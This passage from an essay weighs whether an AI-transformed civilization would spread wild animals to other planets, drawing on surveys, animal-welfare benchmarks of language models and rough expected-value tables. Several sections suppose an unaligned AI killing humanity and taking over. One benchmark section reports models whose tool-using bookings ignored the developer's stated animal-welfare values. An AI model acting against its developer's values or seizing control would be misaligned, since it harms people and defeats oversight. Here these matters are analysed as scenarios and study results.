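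The screwworm is an unusually good target because it is a single species that causes extreme pain, and ranchers will pay to get rid of it. No single species causes hunger, and the usual ways to reduce it are to provide more food, which leads to more animals, or to prevent births. Success against the screwworm would therefore be weak evidence that AI could improve a whole ecosystem.

Mistakes might be hard to reverse. For another part of GUARDIAN, which concerns snakes on Guam, DARPA (2025) asked for gene drives that could immunize a population against an earlier drive or undo it. These might stop a drive that was still spreading, but they couldn't bring back a species that had gone extinct. Keeping a colony of the flies in a laboratory would at least make it possible to reintroduce them.

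Some people object to helping wild animals even when the help works, because they value nature for being outside human control. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), which publishes on ethics, describes gene drives as "an unprecedented attempt to exert control over the natural world". The objection seems weak against a single eradication. When screwworms reached the wild deer of the Florida Keys in 2016, the US government spent about $3.2 million eliminating the outbreak, and the deer were no less wild afterwards. The objection is much stronger against Pearce's proposal, under which a wolf might no longer hunt and machines would correct its descendants' genes forever. Someone could reasonably prefer some suffering in the wild to a planet run like a zoo, though the animals would be the ones suffering.

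### Would a new ecosystem be easier?

Designers who started with an empty habitat would have some advantages over people trying to repair a forest on Earth. They could leave out screwworms instead of eradicating them. They could choose animals that have few young, such as box turtles, and count every one from the first day, which would give them data that are missing on Earth. If AI predicted that a new species would cause trouble, they could test the prediction in one small habitat before adding the species to others. They could also begin again with fewer species without any animal losing its home.

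Forests on Earth have already lasted a long time, unlike the mix of animals that people chose for Biosphere 2. AI might do better, but it would have few working examples of designed ecosystems to learn from, because nobody designed the ecosystems that have lasted for centuries.

Evolution would also continue after the designers had finished. They might, for example, introduce a frog engineered to lay only ten eggs. A mutation that gave its carriers 10% more surviving young could spread from one frog in a million to half the population in about 145 generations, and the surplus tadpoles would return. New parasites could similarly evolve from harmless species. In a space habitat, keepers could watch for such changes and replace the frogs when necessary, but on the open surface of a terraformed planet they would have to monitor billions of ponds for as long as the frogs lived there.

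## Would a civilization with advanced AI spread wildlife or help it?

Advanced AI could provide the many machines needed to look after billions of ponds. It is less clear whether anyone would want to use them for that, or would want the ponds in the first place. If people keep control of AI, what happens to wild animals will depend largely on what people like, what they believe about nature and what they can afford.

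### Why wildlife might spread

Many people like the idea of a green Mars. A YouTube video by the science channel Kurzgesagt about terraforming the planet with lasers drew a million views in 17 hours. David van Beveren complains in *Kurzgesagt's most recent video promoting the introducing of wild life* that the video promotes seeding other planets with wildlife and ignores how the animals would suffer. He would send only plants and microbes. One reader replied that raising such an alienating subject in a video for idealistic futurists would probably backfire. If so, the people most interested in terraforming may be the last to hear about the animal suffering it could cause.

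In *wild animal welfare in the far future*, Šimčikas guesses that most people today would rather settle space with humans and wildlife than with machines, even if machines made it easier, because evolution has shaped us to value other people and real nature. He imagines a single aligned AI whose controllers care only about that kind of settlement, so it terraforms many planets for them. Wildlife could also spread without superintelligence. If AI progress stalled, or a world government banned the most powerful systems, humans might settle the galaxy one planet at a time over thousands or millions of years.

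Conservation could add to the demand for spreading wildlife. Conservationists usually count species and habitats, so they would see a second home for an endangered frog as a success whether or not the frogs there lived well. Other people, such as Gros and Mautner, would spread life on principle.

None of these wishes has to be strong to spread wildlife. On Earth, the desire for wilderness competes with the need for farms and housing, and often loses. A civilization with self-building factories could create wilderness with very little effort. If it could terraform all 300 million habitable planets in Šimčikas's estimate, and its citizens cared so little about wilderness that they set aside only one planet in 100,000 for it, there would still be 3,000 planets of wildlife. Šimčikas fears that people might make such a choice out of "weak aesthetic preferences", without ever having thought about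 the animals, or that a few powerful individuals might make it for everyone.

Laws could also preserve wildlife after people had stopped caring about it. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, 2025) gives an example from farming. The US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, so raising animals can bring in money even when nobody wants the meat. If AI systems enforced rules like this one, animal farming could continue after demand for its products had ended. An international agreement that allowed historical practices to continue could similarly preserve wildlife in much its present form.

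Such a rule might even forbid helping the animals. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature a right to maintain its life cycles. If settlers copied that clause into a charter for Mars and an AI system enforced it literally, giving frogs contraceptives might be illegal, because a frog's life cycle includes thousands of tadpoles dying.

### Why there might be little of it

Machines can settle space more easily than animals can, so they are likely to reach most planets first and may put them to other uses before anyone can create habitats for wildlife. The people who follow may not have bodies. In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025), Jamie Harris, who moved from farmed-animal advocacy into work on AI, expects most future "humans" to be digital people, who could experience nature in simulations.

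People who kept their bodies might prefer space habitats to planets. Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity and engineering can't change that, while the managers of a rotating habitat can choose its gravity, climate and day length. The managers would also have good reasons to keep most animals out, since few people would want mosquitoes and some species could get out of control, as ants did in Biosphere 2.

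People might not take better care of animals in such a managed place, even though they had put them there. The record on Earth is discouraging. Humans choose when a battery hen hatches, what she eats and when she dies, but she still does not have a good life.

Vaintrob and West expect animals to lose their economic uses too. Tractors replaced oxen, the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons, and they think some technology, perhaps one not yet invented, will replace farm animals. This would affect wild animals less. Hardly anyone keeps wild frogs for profit, for example, so people who want them around would still want them after animal farming ended.

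Vaintrob and West reach much the same conclusion. The scenarios they can imagine in which AI has transformed the world and animals still exist "generally rely on some sort of sentimentality", such as an attachment to nature or a moral view about it. They therefore think wild animals are the most likely source of any remaining animal suffering, although nostalgia might keep some farms open.

### How far can anyone see?

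The review took Vaintrob and West two or three days. Both mostly think about AI and know less about animal advocacy, and they describe the result as research notes with rough takes. They are more confident that the long run is hard to predict than they are about any particular outcome. They expect most things about the world to have changed by about 2035, and argue that trying to help animals that live after such an upheaval could just as easily harm them. Unless someone can give a concrete reason why an effect would last, they would count its long-run value as roughly zero.

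Lewis Bollard, who makes grants for farm animal welfare, thought this went too far. He sketched six possible versions of 2050 and asked whether a McDonald's promise to use cage-free eggs would still matter in each. In three it would not, for example because everyone had become a digital mind or ate cell-grown meat. In the other three McDonald's survived, and he saw no obvious reason for it to drop the promise. West answered that even the normal-looking futures were probably stranger than Bollard imagined. Companies already feel able to abandon such pledges when eggs cost 40% more, West argued, and an upheaval of the entire global order would give them a better excuse.

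People were fond of nature long before companies had egg policies. That fondness survived the move from villages to cities, and people who work indoors still pay to sleep in forests. So the forecast that some people will want wildlife seems more reliable than most forecasts about life after advanced AI. It is far less certain how much wildlife they will want and in what condition.

### Why a civilization might help

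People have come to care about more kinds of animals over time, and this may continue. The blogger jlmasterson collects hopeful evidence in *What success looks like for animals*. In a survey of 14,131 adults in 13 EU countries and the UK, about half supported national bans on intensive octopus farming and fewer than one in five opposed them. California banned such farms in 2024 with a law that mentions octopuses' intelligence. Masterson thinks AI could speed up such changes by revealing more about animals' minds. Project CETI, for example, uses machine learning to study how sperm whales communicate.

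Economic change might help as well. Masterson points out that Britain turned against slavery during the Industrial Revolution, when manufacturers depended less on income from slaves. If AI made animal-free meat cheaper than meat from animals, people could take a pig's interests seriously without paying more for meat.

These examples all concern harm that humans cause. People can spare an octopus life on a farm just by leaving it in the sea, where it will lay tens of thousands of eggs and nearly all of its young will die. Someone could become steadily more considerate towards animals and conclude that we should leave wild ones alone.

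Greater wealth would make helping wild animals more affordable, just as it would make spreading them more affordable. Treating every wild mammal at a dollar each would cost about a thousandth of the world's yearly output today, and about a millionth in an economy 1,000 times as large. People with only a mild preference for healthy animals might pay that and barely notice the expense. So wealth doesn't favour either outcome by itself. A rich civilization could easily satisfy someone who wants a wood full of birds and would prefer the birds to be well, but it could do little for the birds if that person insisted that nobody intervene in the wood.

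The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more general reason for hope in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that people sometimes do good things because they are good but rarely do bad things because they are bad, so deliberate effort should push the future in a good direction. MacAskill takes wild animals seriously, and thinks it quite possible that their lives are on average worse than nothing. But his argument is weakest in their case, because people can cause animals to suffer without wanting to. For example, settlers who made ponds for their own enjoyment would also create tadpoles that suffer and die.

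In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should think for as long as necessary about what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. People who did this would have to consider wild animals' suffering before seeding other planets with life. But Ord is recommending this reflection, not predicting it, and settlers eager to plant forests may not wait for it to finish.

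### What do people say they want?

No one seems to have published a survey on whether people would take wild animals to other worlds if they knew how those animals would probably live. Šimčikas suggested that surveys could investigate a related question, whether people would want to settle space with digital or biological minds.

Animal Charity Evaluators' *Does Animal Advocacy Messaging Influence Support for Policies Affecting Wild-animal Suffering?* comes closest to addressing this question. In 2016 the organization surveyed 612 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One question described terraforming as making a planet habitable for plants "and eventually animals, including humans", and asked whether respondents would support terraforming Mars if it were cheap. On average, respondents leaned towards supporting this, and towards supporting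 a simulation of Earth's history full of digital organisms that worked just like real ones.

On average, the same people favoured giving birth control to starving deer and treating an elk injured by a wolf, but opposed paving over a wetland for a shopping mall. Animal Charity Evaluators suggests that respondents cared about wild animals but believed that these animals have lives worth living. That fits the answers, although a liking for greenery would also explain some of them. Since the terraforming question mentioned humans, some respondents may have been thinking of cities rather than wild animals.

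Before answering, each person had read one of three leaflets. Two argued for eating fewer animal products, one because of cruelty and the other because of environmental damage, and the third was about homeless shelters. Readers of either leaflet on animal products were more opposed to terraforming and digital ecosystems than readers of the shelter leaflet. These opinions are probably not firm if a single leaflet can shift them. Readers of the environmental leaflet were also the least willing to help the injured elk.

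In a newer British survey from March 2023, 830 people rated ways of helping wild animals from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The survey used the final version of a questionnaire that Sleegers, Moss and colleagues (2025) developed over several studies in *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes*.

| Way of helping wild animals | Average support |
|---|---|
| Helping them in natural disasters | 6.39 |
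| Monitoring and rescuing them | 6.00 |
| Vaccinating and healing them | 5.65 |
| Providing for their basic needs | 5.55 |
| Doing research | 4.51 |
| Controlling their fertility | 4.02 |
| Genetic manipulation | 2.64 |

The most popular measures would help the individual animals they reached, but only the two least popular, fertility control and genetic changes, could do much about the surplus of young. Respondents were neutral about fertility control and mostly against genetic changes. An AI system that followed these preferences might give deer excellent emergency care on a planet where nearly all the tadpoles still died.

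Respondents also tended to agree that wild animals live good lives when humans leave them alone, with an average of 5.05 out of 7. Sleegers and colleagues found that people who held this view cared slightly more about wild animals' suffering, although advocates often blame it for people's indifference. The belief may therefore be fairly harmless on Earth. It could matter more in space, since someone who cares about animals and thinks they live well in the wild has good reason to fill new planets with them.

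The sample came from an online panel and was 62% female. Women cared more about wild animals than men did and were more willing to intervene, so the British public as a whole may be slightly less concerned and less willing to intervene than the sample. In one of the earlier studies, people with stronger environmental attitudes cared more about wild animals but were less willing to intervene in nature. If conservationists end up designing ecosystems for other planets, they may share these attitudes.

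Hearing the case for intervention doesn't reliably increase support for it. Faunalytics' *Wild Animal Suffering* describes an experiment with 1,371 American volunteers, who gave their opinions before and after reading a paragraph in favour of acting. Support for redesigning ecosystems or reducing the number of predators started low and rose by roughly 5% to 10%. But support for the general idea of reducing wild animals' suffering, even if it meant big changes to nature, fell after every version of the paragraph. It fell by nearly 20% when the paragraph used the word "intervention", and by less than 10% when it referred to stewardship or active participation. Perhaps people had agreed with the general idea until they saw what it might involve.

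### How do language models treat wild animals?

If AI systems come to advise on or manage land use, their leanings could matter too. Researchers have built several tests of how language models treat animals. Most of the questions concern farms, and none of the published tests seems to cover terraforming or suffering from natural causes.

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė and colleagues gave models 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. More than half were about animals raised for meat, and 119 were about hunting, the category most relevant to wild animals. The models had to say whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. According to a summary in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), they usually recognized the statements as speciesist but rarely condemned them.

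*AnimalHarmBench 2.0* includes a scenario with only enough resources to help either a wild boar or a farmed animal. One model's answer favoured the boar, partly because of its role in the ecosystem. The grader marked the answer down for prejudice because it relied on the boar being wild, not on how much either animal could suffer. This is only one answer, but it sounds like a conservationist's, and a model that reasoned this way about Mars might value frogs for their role in completing the food web.

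Models probably pick up such attitudes from the human writing they learn from. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* notes that earlier research found models sympathetic towards dogs and dolphins and dismissive of pigs and chickens, much as people are. No study has shown where tadpoles rank, but models are unlikely to be as sympathetic towards them as towards dolphins.

A model's actions may also differ from what it writes about animals, so the travel-agent test has models use tools to book tourist activities, some of which harm animals. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI to be more considerate of animals, published results with and without one added sentence about animal welfare. Higher scores mean the model's bookings did more to spare animals.

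| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 35% |

The *TAC Evaluation Report* found that without the sentence, most models scored zero on animal racing and captive-animal shows. CaML calls the Claude results a failure of alignment, because the document that sets out Claude's values tells it to consider animal welfare. The developer's instructions apparently had little effect on the bookings until the customer repeated them.

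Newer models have replaced all six, and a bullring is very different from a wild habitat such as a frog pond. Still, the test suggests how a capable system might behave if it worked for settlers. Most of these models could give animals much more weight when asked, but few settlers would think to ask on behalf of small wild animals such as tadpoles.

### What would an aligned AI do with a valley?

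Suppose settlers on a warmed Mars ask an aligned AI for a valley like the ones on Earth. It might include ticks if it takes the request literally, but if it works out what the settlers would enjoy, it will leave out ticks and probably anything else that would spoil a walk. People dislike seeing animals in pain, and one statement in the British questionnaire was about being upset by nature documentaries that show it. An AI that served this preference would rescue a limping deer beside the path but would have no reason to help tadpoles dying unseen underwater.

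An AI might instead try to give the settlers what they would want if they understood frogs better. That could lead to less suffering in the valley. But some people who learned how most tadpoles die would still prefer an untouched pond, and the American experiment shows that arguments for intervening can reduce support for it.

In March 2026, the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, focused on wild animals and gave the statement a probability of about 30%. This is one biologist's judgment, and he says he is no expert on AI safety, but he is far from assuming that a future that is good for people would be good for everyone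 else.

### Could today's attitudes become permanent?

People's attitudes to animals have changed before. In 1800 the British Parliament rejected a bill to ban bull-baiting, in which dogs attacked a tethered bull for sport, but it banned the practice in 1835. If a powerful AI had made the attitudes of 1800 permanent, people might still be watching bull-baiting today. AI could lock in today's attitudes in the same way, including the belief that wild animals are fine as long as humans leave them alone.

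An AI system could enforce a founding agreement for far longer than any human institution has lasted, because its copies need not age or change. But someone would have to write an agreement that ruled out amendments, and Vaintrob and West expect that many laws protecting present practices would not last. A permanent agreement could also benefit animals. A ban on sending them to lifeless planets would prevent the suffering there, along with any happiness they would have had.

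Giving AI better values might matter less than it seems if AI systems have to compete with each other. Vaintrob and West compare them to farmers, who may care about their animals but go out of business if they spend much more on them than their rivals do. Similarly, AI systems that used resources to help frogs might lose out to ones that didn't. This worry is strongest where many systems compete for land and energy, because a single system with no rivals could be generous without losing out.

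Concern for animals could also backfire if it were too crude. Vaintrob and West imagine an AI whose fixed ideas about what is good for farm animals lead it to keep farms going when they would otherwise have disappeared. An AI that had learned only that frogs are valuable might likewise make more frogs.

### Moret's proposal

The philosopher Adrià Moret wants AI to count animals' interests directly, whether or not humans care about them. His 2023 proposal adapts coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under it, a superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish they were, and act on whatever they would then agree on. Moret's version, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, includes every sentient being, which could mean digital minds as well as animals.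 He argues that this would make vast amounts of suffering much less likely.

Suppose 1,000 settlers would each gain one unit of welfare from having ponds in their valley, while the animals in the ponds would lose 10,000 units in total. If each settler, after careful thought, cared enough about the animals to reduce that gain by 0.2 units, the settlers would still gain 800 units overall. An AI would therefore dig the ponds if it counted only human wishes, but not if it also counted the animals' losses.

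Yudkowsky's version might sometimes lead to the same answer, because wiser humans might decide that animals should count fully. Moret argues that animals shouldn't have to depend on this. People would not accept an AI that looked after their children only as much as their neighbours, on reflection, happened to care about them.

His proposal is hard to apply to wild animals. A person who knew more would still be a person, but a frog that understood ecology would be so unlike a real frog that it is unclear whose wishes the AI would be working out. It may be easier to ask what would be good for the frog as it is. Even then, animals' interests conflict, as when a heron needs to eat a tadpole to survive. If mites were sentient and every sentient being counted equally, the interests of soil mites would outweigh everyone else's. Giving mites less weight might be reasonable, but humans would at first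 have to choose the weights.

Moret's AI would have a reason to protect the frogs in an existing pond, but frogs that don't exist yet have no interests for it to consider. It could only estimate how their lives would go, and for that it would need the data about tadpoles that biologists still lack.

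## Does the risk weaken the case for preventing human extinction from AI?

Work to stop AI from wiping out humanity also makes it more likely that people will take wild animals to other planets. If most of those animals would have bad lives, this is a downside of the work. Estimating its size means comparing how much wildlife there would be if humanity survived with how much there would be if AI killed everyone. There could still be wildlife without us, because wild animals could outlive us and the AI could spread them.

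### What would extinction leave behind?

A pandemic that killed every human would leave nearly all wild animals alive. Forest and scrub would grow over abandoned farmland, so wild animal numbers would soon grow. Without people releasing sterile flies to control them, screwworms would spread north until the winters were too cold for them to survive. Frogs could go on laying thousands of eggs for perhaps another billion years, and nobody would help the tadpoles unless another intelligent species evolved.

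An unaligned AI could do more damage. It might cover the land with solar panels and mines to power and build its machines, and the frogs would die much as they do when people drain a marsh to build houses. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) lists misaligned AI among the few causes of human extinction that other life on Earth might not survive. But an AI could instead get its materials from asteroids and leave the ponds alone.

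An AI that caused human extinction might even create animals. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) considers an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of a pointless goal. He argues that it would still need science and might experiment on sentient creatures. Another AI might have learned to value forests from human writing without learning to care enough about humans.

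| Outcome | Wildlife on Earth | Wildlife elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | Continues, perhaps with help | People may create it or relieve it |
| AI kills everyone and uses up Earth | Ends | AI may create it |
| AI kills everyone but ignores nature | Continues without human help | AI may create it |
| A pandemic kills everyone | Continues and expands, with nobody to help | None from Earth, unless another species learns to leave |

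For someone who thinks wild animals have good lives, human extinction from AI could therefore be much worse than from a pandemic. Someone who thinks their lives are bad might find some consolation in the end of Earth's wildlife, although animals that starved under the solar panels would suffer before they died.

### A rough calculation

In Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026), a live discussion on the EA Forum, one participant estimated a 0.1% chance, or perhaps much less, that an unaligned AI would spread animals to other planets. The participant, who works in animal welfare and posts as Jo_, thought an AI friendly to humans was at least ten times as likely to do so.

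Suppose survivors have a 1% chance of creating a million Earth-sized biospheres, and an unaligned AI has a 0.1% chance. A million is one in 300 of the galaxy's habitable planets, by Šimčikas's estimate. Survivors would create 10,000 biospheres in expectation, and the AI would create 1,000. If each biosphere contains one unit of net wild animal suffering, survival adds 9,000 units in expectation.

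Survivors might also relieve the suffering on Earth, but that would help only one biosphere. Ending its net suffering would be worth one unit, and making its animals as happy as they had been miserable would be worth two. These gains would be smaller if the AI would have destroyed Earth's wildlife, because the suffering would have ended anyway and survivors could be credited only with any happiness they added. Jim Buhler made a similar point about farms in the debate's main thread, Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026). He argued that ending animal farming can't be counted as a benefit of AI safety, because an AI that killed all the farmers would end it too.

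Helping Earth's animals would matter more if hardly anyone expected life to spread. But even if the chances of spreading life were a thousand times smaller, at one in 100,000 for human survivors and one in a million for an unaligned AI, human survival would still add an expected nine biospheres.

The result is different if people survive but never leave Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that humanity has so far affected wild animals mainly by taking over their habitats, which reduces their numbers, and that people might eventually improve the lives of those that remain. Someone who thinks wild animals have bad lives would then have two reasons to prefer human survival to extinction in a pandemic.

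### What would reverse the result?

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Negative numbers mean net suffering, and each biosphere counts for one unit unless otherwise noted.

| Change | If humanity survives | If AI causes extinction | Effect of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10,000 | −1,000 | 9,000 worse |
| Wild animals have good lives, worth +1 per biosphere | +10,000 | +1,000 | 9,000 better |
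| Survivors make a quarter of their biospheres good | −5,000 | −1,000 | 4,000 worse |
| Survivors make half of their biospheres good | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 better |
| Survivors also have a 1% chance of relieving a million planets that already have animals | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 better |
| After extinction, another civilization has a 50% chance of arriving, and then a 1% chance of creating a million biospheres | −10,000 | −6,000 | 4,000 worse |
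| The same, but another civilization is certain to arrive | −10,000 | −11,000 | 1,000 better |
| Unaligned AI has a 2% chance of spreading wildlife | −10,000 | −20,000 | 10,000 better |

If wild animals have good lives, the same million biospheres are a reason to want humanity to survive. Uncertainty about whether their lives are good reduces the expected harm from survival but doesn't necessarily turn it into a benefit. Someone who thinks each biosphere has a 60% chance of being worth −1 unit and a 40% chance of being worth +1 should expect −0.2 units from each, and so should expect survival to make things 1,800 units worse.

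Survivors create ten times as many biospheres as the AI, so preventing extinction is better for wild animals only if humane design is fairly common. Survivors would have to make more than 45% of their biospheres as good as the others are bad. If they could only remove the net suffering, without creating net happiness, they would have to remove it from more than 90% of them.

Relieving suffering on other planets could have a large effect if many planets already have animals. David Pearce calls such efforts "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik doubts that they would make up for the wildlife people would spread. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, and any that exists may be mostly bacteria or plants. Environmentalists would probably ask people to leave it alone, and other people might not want to spend the energy. A capsule of microbes is also easier to launch than a machine that can improve a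 whole biosphere.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful. In a rough estimate for someone who cares only about reducing what is bad, they guess there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains things such a person would want to help. If it does, they assume future agents would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relief. They also assume these agents would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on malicious ones. For every 100 units of altruistic spending, then, about 5 on average would go to relieving existing suffering, twice the 2.5 that would go to creating more.

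They call these numbers wild guesses and the result an upper bound. The estimate also counts only intended harm, which is a more serious problem for this question. It leaves out, for example, the tadpoles that would suffer in forests that settlers create because they like forests. If such unintended harm were as large as the intended harm, the advantage would disappear.

Tomasik has also worked out when it would be better for humanity to expand than to leave space to aliens. Suppose human expansion would be worth −0.5 and alien expansion −1, because humans are more compassionate. If *P* is the chance that aliens would come later, expansion by humans is better when *P* is above 50%. But humans may lose control of their own expansion to something no kinder than the aliens, such as a rogue AI. If the chance of that is also 50%, expansion from Earth is worth

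0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75,

and it is better only if *P* is above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come. He adds that even the starting assumption may be wrong, because minds that humans created might resemble ours more closely and so suffer in more of the ways we care about.

The possibility that aliens or another species from Earth would settle the galaxy in our place matters more if humans go extinct from a pandemic than from AI. After a pandemic, nothing from Earth would stop aliens from settling the galaxy, and another species on Earth might settle it in a few hundred million years. An unaligned AI would probably settle it first and might keep everyone else out.

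Tremlett suggested another reason the effect could go the other way. More capable AIs may be harder to align, and terraforming planets may take an extremely capable one. So AI may be unaligned in most worlds where it terraforms planets. Jo_ replied that AI may not become much harder to align as it improves, and that terraforming may not need the most capable systems.

Tremlett's conclusion also doesn't settle whether aligning an AI would make it more likely to spread wildlife. Suppose that 99 of every 100 AIs able to terraform planets are unaligned, and that an aligned AI is ten times as likely as an unaligned one to do so. Unaligned AIs would then be responsible for about ten times as much wildlife as aligned ones, because there are so many more of them. But aligning any one of them would still make it ten times as likely to spread wildlife. For Tremlett's argument to show that alignment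 reduces the spread of wildlife, an unaligned AI would have to be more likely than people to want animals on other planets.

### People and digital minds

All these figures leave out the more than eight billion people alive today. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that their early deaths would be an enormous harm even if creating future people had no value. The figures also leave out future people and the digital minds that could outnumber both people and wild animals.

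The number of good human lives needed to outweigh a bad biosphere depends on how much small animals count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which humanity spreads through space much as it is now, along with farmed and wild animals. The future came out good when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number.

How much ants count relative to people depends heavily on whether they are weighted by neuron count or by its square root. A person has about 86 billion neurons and an ant has roughly 250,000, so one person counts the same as 344,000 ants by neuron count but only about 590 by the square root. Estimates of the number of ants on Earth range from about 20 quadrillion to 50 quadrillion, or roughly 2.5 million to 6 million per person. Ants alone would then count for 7 to 17 times as much as humanity by neuron count,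 and about 4,000 to 10,000 times as much by the square root. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far fewer animals per person in space, which helps people outweigh animals by neuron count. They warn that changing other uncertain assumptions, such as how well humans and insects live, could reverse the result again.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue more generally that powerful future agents are likely to put more effort into creating happy minds than miserable ones, because few people want others to suffer for its own sake, while many want others to be happy. They conclude that expansion into space looks good on most welfarist views, though not on strongly suffering-focused ones. Their argument, like MacAskill's, is weakest for wild animals, which people can harm without meaning to. It may not hold for digital minds either. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued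 Human Survival*, notes that our abysmal treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat other minds that we see mainly as tools.

The total also depends on one's view of population ethics. Gottlieb (2023) compares several views in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* If total welfare matters, 9,000 bad biospheres are 9,000 times as bad as one. If average welfare matters, copies of Earth's wildlife would leave the average among wild animals unchanged, though they would lower the overall average if people are better off than animals. Gottlieb notes that the average view also has a strange implication, which is that adding a few miserable people can be better than adding a larger number of happy people who are slightly less happy than average.

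Other people hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so a happy person who is never born loses nothing. Some of them still think it is bad to create a miserable animal. For them, a bigger future brings mainly risks, and the case for preventing extinction depends mostly on how extinction would affect the people and animals alive now.

So a large negative number for wildlife doesn't determine whether survival is good overall. If survival also led to digital minds with 20,000 units of net happiness, the total would be 11,000 units better than extinction. If the digital minds were miserable, the total could be far worse than with wildlife alone.

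This is roughly Jo_'s position. Jo_ expects AGI to be bad for animals on average, and worse for them if it goes well for humans, because a small chance of spreading wildlife outweighs the more likely good outcomes. But Jo_ also wrote that this "doesn't flip the sign of AI safety work". Jo_ is not confident in this judgment, expects digital minds to matter more than animals, and has no idea what would happen otherwise. These are good reasons not to act on the wildlife estimate alone, but they don't show that AI safety work is good overall. Someone who is sure that digital minds can't feel would need another reason to support AI safety work, such as the value of human lives.

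Other participants in the debate disagreed about how much anyone can know. MaxReith treated good and bad outcomes as equally likely and still reached a slightly negative conclusion, because creating biospheres on other planets could greatly increase suffering. Buhler thought so many considerations could reverse the answer that no one could rely on it in either direction. In an earlier forum debate, *Discussion Thread* (2025), Zach Groff had said that a future in which civilization survives has positive value, "but not robustly" so.

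### Prevent the future or improve it?

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving aside happiness and any compromises between people with different values. He still advises people who want to reduce suffering to focus on improving how colonization goes rather than on whether it happens. He thinks someone will probably develop the technology anyway, and that only extreme measures could stop them.

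The starting figures support his advice. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. If advocates persuaded future settlers to be more careful, so that their chance of spreading wildlife fell from 1% to 0.9%, they would prevent 800 biospheres in expectation. The probability of extinction would have to rise by almost nine percentage points to prevent as many, which would mean more than 700 million human deaths in expectation. Making settlers more careful would not require anyone's death, though nobody knows how hard it would be.

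In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis reaches the related conclusion that the less valuable we expect the future to be, the more effort should move from preventing extinction to improving the lives of those who will exist. This is a claim about priorities, so someone could accept it and still want others to keep working to prevent extinction.

Humanity could also survive but put off settling space. In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued for delaying as long as possible. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres mainly fears war, because colonies would evolve into different species, live too far apart for any government to keep the peace, and develop terrible weapons. Wildlife comes up only in a list of things that someone, somewhere would probably do, including creating "new biospheres in which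 wild animals are subject to Darwinian misery".

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that aggression comes from biological evolution and may not persist in beings that no longer evolve as we did. He also argues that attackers would have to cross enormous distances to reach well-prepared defenders, and would gain little because billions of undefended stars offer the same resources. Philosophical Disquisitions adds that isolated colonies would have less to fight over than people who share one crowded planet.

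These are reasonable objections to Torres's prediction of war, but they hardly affect the worry about wildlife, since a peaceful colony could spread wild animals to a planet as easily as a warlike one. Ćirković replies to Torres on wildlife that if humanity stayed home and died out, wild animals would keep suffering on Earth and on countless other habitable planets. That may be true, but it favours settling space only if people would relieve more suffering than they spread. Even if a million planets already have suffering animals, creating another 10,000 such planets makes things worse.

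Torres also proposed replacing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the chance of an acceptable outcome for humanity, with "maximin", which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the wildlife calculation, the worst outcome is a million miserable biospheres both if people survive and if an unaligned AI takes over. Probabilities don't matter under maximin, so it gives no reason to prefer extinction from AI. It would favour surviving and staying home if people could be sure of staying there.

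Keeping people on Earth would be hard to enforce, and Ćirković thinks the necessary controls could cause more suffering than they prevented. Slower AI development might delay expansion without a ban on space travel. Tristan Katz, another participant in Tremlett's thread, gave AGI about a 20% chance of turning out well for animals and called it a terrible gamble that people shouldn't take. If people avoided extinction by not building the most powerful AI, they would have more time to think about wildlife before they could terraform planets.

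People who survive could also decide later not to spread life. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds only modestly to the value of survival. They illustrate why with made-up numbers, distinguishing good agents, who would act on the moral view we would hold after careful thought, from indifferent agents, who would not.

| If careful thought favours | Indifferent agents settle space | Good agents settle space |
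|---|---|---|
| A suffering-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| A balanced view | −5 | +100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the expected value is −3.75. Good agents who came to hold the suffering-focused view would choose not to settle space, which changes the −10 to zero and raises the expected value to −1.25. Indifferent agents would settle space anyway, so the option to stop leaves the worst case at −100.

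### Why not welcome extinction?

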